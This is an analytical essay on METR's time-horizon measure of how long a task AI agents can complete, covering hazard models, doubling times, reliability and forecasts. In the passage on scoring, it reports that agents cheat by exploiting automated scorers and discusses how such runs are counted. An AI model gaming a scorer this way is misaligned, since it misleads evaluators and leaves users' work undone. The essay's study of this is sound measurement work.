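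Difficulty must also vary as much among long tasks as among short ones, which seems doubtful. Suppose that every hour of a task has a 10% chance of requiring something the agent can't do in any run, such as using a tool it doesn't understand, and that the agent otherwise makes no mistakes. Longer tasks are then more likely to be impossible. The agent solves each task either every time or never, so two runs both succeed as often as one does. The test would give 1/k = 0, as though the hazard rose infinitely steeply, even though the obstacles are spread evenly and no error leads to another. GPT-5's results are partly like this, since for about two thirds of the tasks in METR's example, it succeeded either every time or never. Some of the apparent rise in the hazard may therefore reflect missing skills rather than compounding errors.

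Finally, k describes what happens during a run only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because METR never measures the same task at two lengths. An eight-hour task may be a different kind of task, with a design problem that no one-hour task contains. In that case, k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for the agent faster than they get longer for people. Zhao points out that METR's data fit this explanation and compounding errors equally well.

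### Experiments that would measure it directly

Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to see how the hazard changes within it. Zhao suggests nested tasks, where the short version is the start of the long one. For example, a programming project could have a test after one, two, four and eight hours of human work, and an agent could attempt the whole project 50 times. If 40 runs pass the two-hour test and 30 of those pass the four-hour test, the chance of failure between the two is 25% for that project. Hard projects can't drop out of the comparison, because every run attempts the same project.

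The hazard can still fall without the agent repairing anything, because runs that happen to begin with a better design will survive longer. To rule this out, the researchers could start half of the runs from a correct version of the project at the two-hour point, and the other half from the same version with one planted error. Since the two sets of runs would differ only in the error, any difference in success at four hours must come from the error or from chance.

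The same experiment could measure the repair rate r in the three-state model if a program checked after every step whether the planted error remained. Planting several errors in some runs would show whether each additional error makes new mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues did this with running totals, where a wrong number is easy to insert and score. In a software project, the difficult part would be planting errors that resemble the ones agents make.

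## Whether the gains in task length will continue

The tasks that agents can complete have become much longer. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three years later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, roughly 180 times as long.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour |
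| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | reported June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored |

The first five figures are from METR's newer task suite, and the first four predate the correction of a modeling mistake in March 2026. METR (2026) found that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

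In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

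### Why the doubling times differ

Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their coauthors (2025) found in METR's original paper that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. With the newer suite, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period and 89 days for models released since 2024. Later estimates are mostly around four months.

The choice of period explains much of the difference, but the choice of tasks also matters. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon on the original suite rose from about 9 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, doubling every 5.3 months. On the newer suite, the horizon for the same two models rose from about 4 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, doubling every 3.7 months.

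Nguyen and Fithian found that between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. This could also have made growth look faster as models passed through that range. But it doesn't explain all of the recent speed, because the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both well above that range. If we take the full 20% off the Opus 4.5 figure, it doubled about every 4.3 months.

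Errors in the recorded human times affect the growth rate less than they affect the horizons. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how these times were treated and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true growth could be faster than it appears.

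Small differences in the doubling time have large effects on forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, two years of growth would give:

| Doubling time | 50% horizon in February 2028 | In working time |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 130 hours | about three weeks |
| 4 months | 770 hours | about four and a half months |
| 89 days | 3,500 hours | nearly two years |

### The case for extrapolating

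The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The trend has continued through several generations of models, and people understand the test's unit of measurement.

METR uses an exponential curve because it fit the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejects an S-shaped logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But it also points out that the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so we can't use the good fit so far to predict when growth might slow. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a measured result, not a law.

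A forecast of useful long work therefore needs three further premises:

1. The horizon measures how well agents do useful long tasks.
2. The causes of past growth will continue, or others will replace them.
3. Progress on tasks that a program can score carries over to tasks that it can't.

### A test that is running out of tasks

The first premise has become harder to check because the best models now solve most of METR's tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its current suite, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a four-month doubling time, going from the lower value to the upper would take about 15 months.

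Cheating adds to the problem. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find runs that exploited the scoring, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 20 long tasks honestly, cheats on another 8 and fails the remaining 4. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the reviewers exclude those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The 50% horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

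Whether the trend seems to continue can depend on the rule for scoring cheating. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be behind Mythos Preview, but at 270 hours it would be more than four doublings above its lowest estimate, or about 18 months of growth. The right rule also depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate an agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. But the same rule makes sense for measuring how useful the agent is, because a run that only fooled the scorer does not complete the user's work.

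### Whether reliability keeps up

A 50% chance of success is too low for most work that nobody checks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours, which is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon.

METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, the higher-reliability horizons grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon but stay a fixed number of doublings behind it. On METR's curve with a slope of β = 1, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind, or eight months at the four-month rate. The 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or more than two years behind at that rate. A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

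These delays depend heavily on the assumed curve. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint by Mahendrakar, who argues that the choice of curve hardly affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability. Zhao also cites a post by Moss, in which allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Similar trends at 50% and 80% are therefore only weak evidence about the trend at 99%.

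Repeated runs give a more direct measure of consistency. In another preprint that Zhao cites, Merlet Echavarría estimated the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four runs. This length averaged about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, the agent would need an 84% success rate on each run, and with β = 1 the horizon would be 5.3 times shorter. The actual reduction is smaller because agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on the same task. This consistency helps someone who gives an agent the same kind of work every day and already knows the agent can do it, but not someone with a new task.

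### Fewer errors or better recovery

METR's success rates don't show why the horizon has grown, but the three-state model allows a rough estimate of how much came from fewer errors and how much from repair. In that model, the typical length of a run is proportional to 1/(qf), where q is the error rate and f is the fraction of errors that prove fatal. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by a factor of about 54. In the TRAVERSE study, whose runs came mostly from 2025 models, software agents still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they made an identifiable first mistake. If we treat the other 28% as the fatal fraction, repair makes runs about 3.6 times as long. The remaining factor of 15 would have to come from fewer errors. If GPT-4 already repaired some of its mistakes, the share due to fewer errors is even larger.

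This is only a rough guide, because the two sets of tasks differ and some of the recovered runs succeeded because the mistake didn't matter. "Fewer errors" also includes learning to do things that earlier models couldn't do at all. Still, it would be hard to explain most of the growth by recovery alone, because f would have to fall from 100% to under 2%.

By the same calculation, runs would be 2.8 times as long if agents repaired 90% of their errors instead of 72%, and 28 times as long if they repaired 99%. The larger increase is nearly five doublings, or about 19 months of growth at the recent rate. Agents could achieve these gains without making fewer errors, but they would have to notice mistakes that they now miss.

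In Zhao's estimates, the hazard tends to rise more steeply during a task for models with longer horizons. We wouldn't expect this if these models had become better at recovering late in a run. But Zhao declines to interpret the pattern, because it could come from where METR's tasks fall on each model's curve. A better comparison would be to give successive generations of models the same unfinished tasks with the same errors planted in them.

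Part of the growth may come from better harnesses rather than better models. Chen and colleagues argue that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, and that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. METR chooses a harness for each model it tests, so the horizon measures the model and harness together.

### Whether the causes will persist

The source of the gains in the models themselves seems to have changed at least once. OpenAI recently published a graph of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that this measure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining has improved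 again since GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

If training after pretraining drove the growth in task length, some of that pace may be hard to repeat. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute. A developer can increase it 50-fold while raising the total by only about half, but the next 50-fold increase would multiply the total by about 17. Such a large increase is therefore possible only once for so little extra compute, though reinforcement learning can still become more efficient and pretraining can contribute again.

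AI systems that help with AI research could instead speed up the gains. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimated speedup as 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI.

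According to Naam, about five points on the Epoch index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon in METR's data. If this relationship held, a model family that gained points twice as fast would double its horizon in half the time. But the index also depends on the third premise. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, ordinary growth after that period would look like an acceleration.

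The evidence also depends on models that the public can't test. thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could still support the argument that there was a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, since a company can spend more on staff and experiments without increasing training compute any faster.

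METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR considered most useful out of the published report, so outsiders can't properly check this judgment.

### Work that a program can't score

The third premise has some support. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the horizons themselves differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If only the starting points differed, other fields would follow software after a delay. But such comparisons include only domains where someone can score the results, so they may leave out the fields where progress is slowest.

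METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when the whole result is judged instead of being scored by a program. The November update tested models on such work. They designed new evaluations for AI systems, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work, according to Newsroom America.

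Slow feedback probably explains part of this weakness. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction works, so developers have few rewards to train on and the agent gets little evidence about whether to change its plan.

Naam's objection concerns work closer to METR's tasks. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how often AI completes tasks that their own staff give it. From these figures, Naam infers horizons at 80% success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. Horizons predicted from the models' scores on the Epoch index are roughly six hours for Google (41 times as long) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

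Some of this gap comes from how METR defines task length. A two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a skilled person who is new to the project. Naam notes that someone who knows the code might finish it up to ten times faster, so 16 minutes of an expert's time could correspond to as much as 160 minutes on METR's scale. That would reduce the gap at OpenAI to about a factor of three.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the trend by five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. But that period is so short that we would expect only one doubling at the four-month rate.

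A change in the mix of tasks could also hide an improvement. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 95% on routine requests and from 30% to 60% on difficult ones. If researchers respond by raising the share of difficult requests from 10% to 50%, the overall success rate rises only from 75% to 77.5%. Testing old and new models on the same sample of real requests would show how much the change in mix affects the overall rate.

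### What forecasters conclude

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already seemed much too conservative by March, when Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. She didn't take that figure literally, because the estimate rests on few long tasks.

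Her concern has since grown. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as writing that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, in 2027. For forecasts like these to hold, the horizon trend must continue, and AI systems must either take over the parts of research that depend on judgment, where they were weak in METR's November tests, or make up for that weakness with faster coding and experiments.

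The sceptics dispute different premises. Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising but thinks they misrepresent real work. Ord doubts that anyone knows the horizons at 99% reliability. LeCun now accepts that language models do well in coding, so a longer horizon on software tasks would not be evidence against his current view. The gains are evidence against his original argument, however. If the error rate is constant within a task and errors are not repaired, a 180-fold increase in the horizon requires an error rate about 180 times lower. Developers achieved this, or the same effect through repair, without the redesign he said was necessary.
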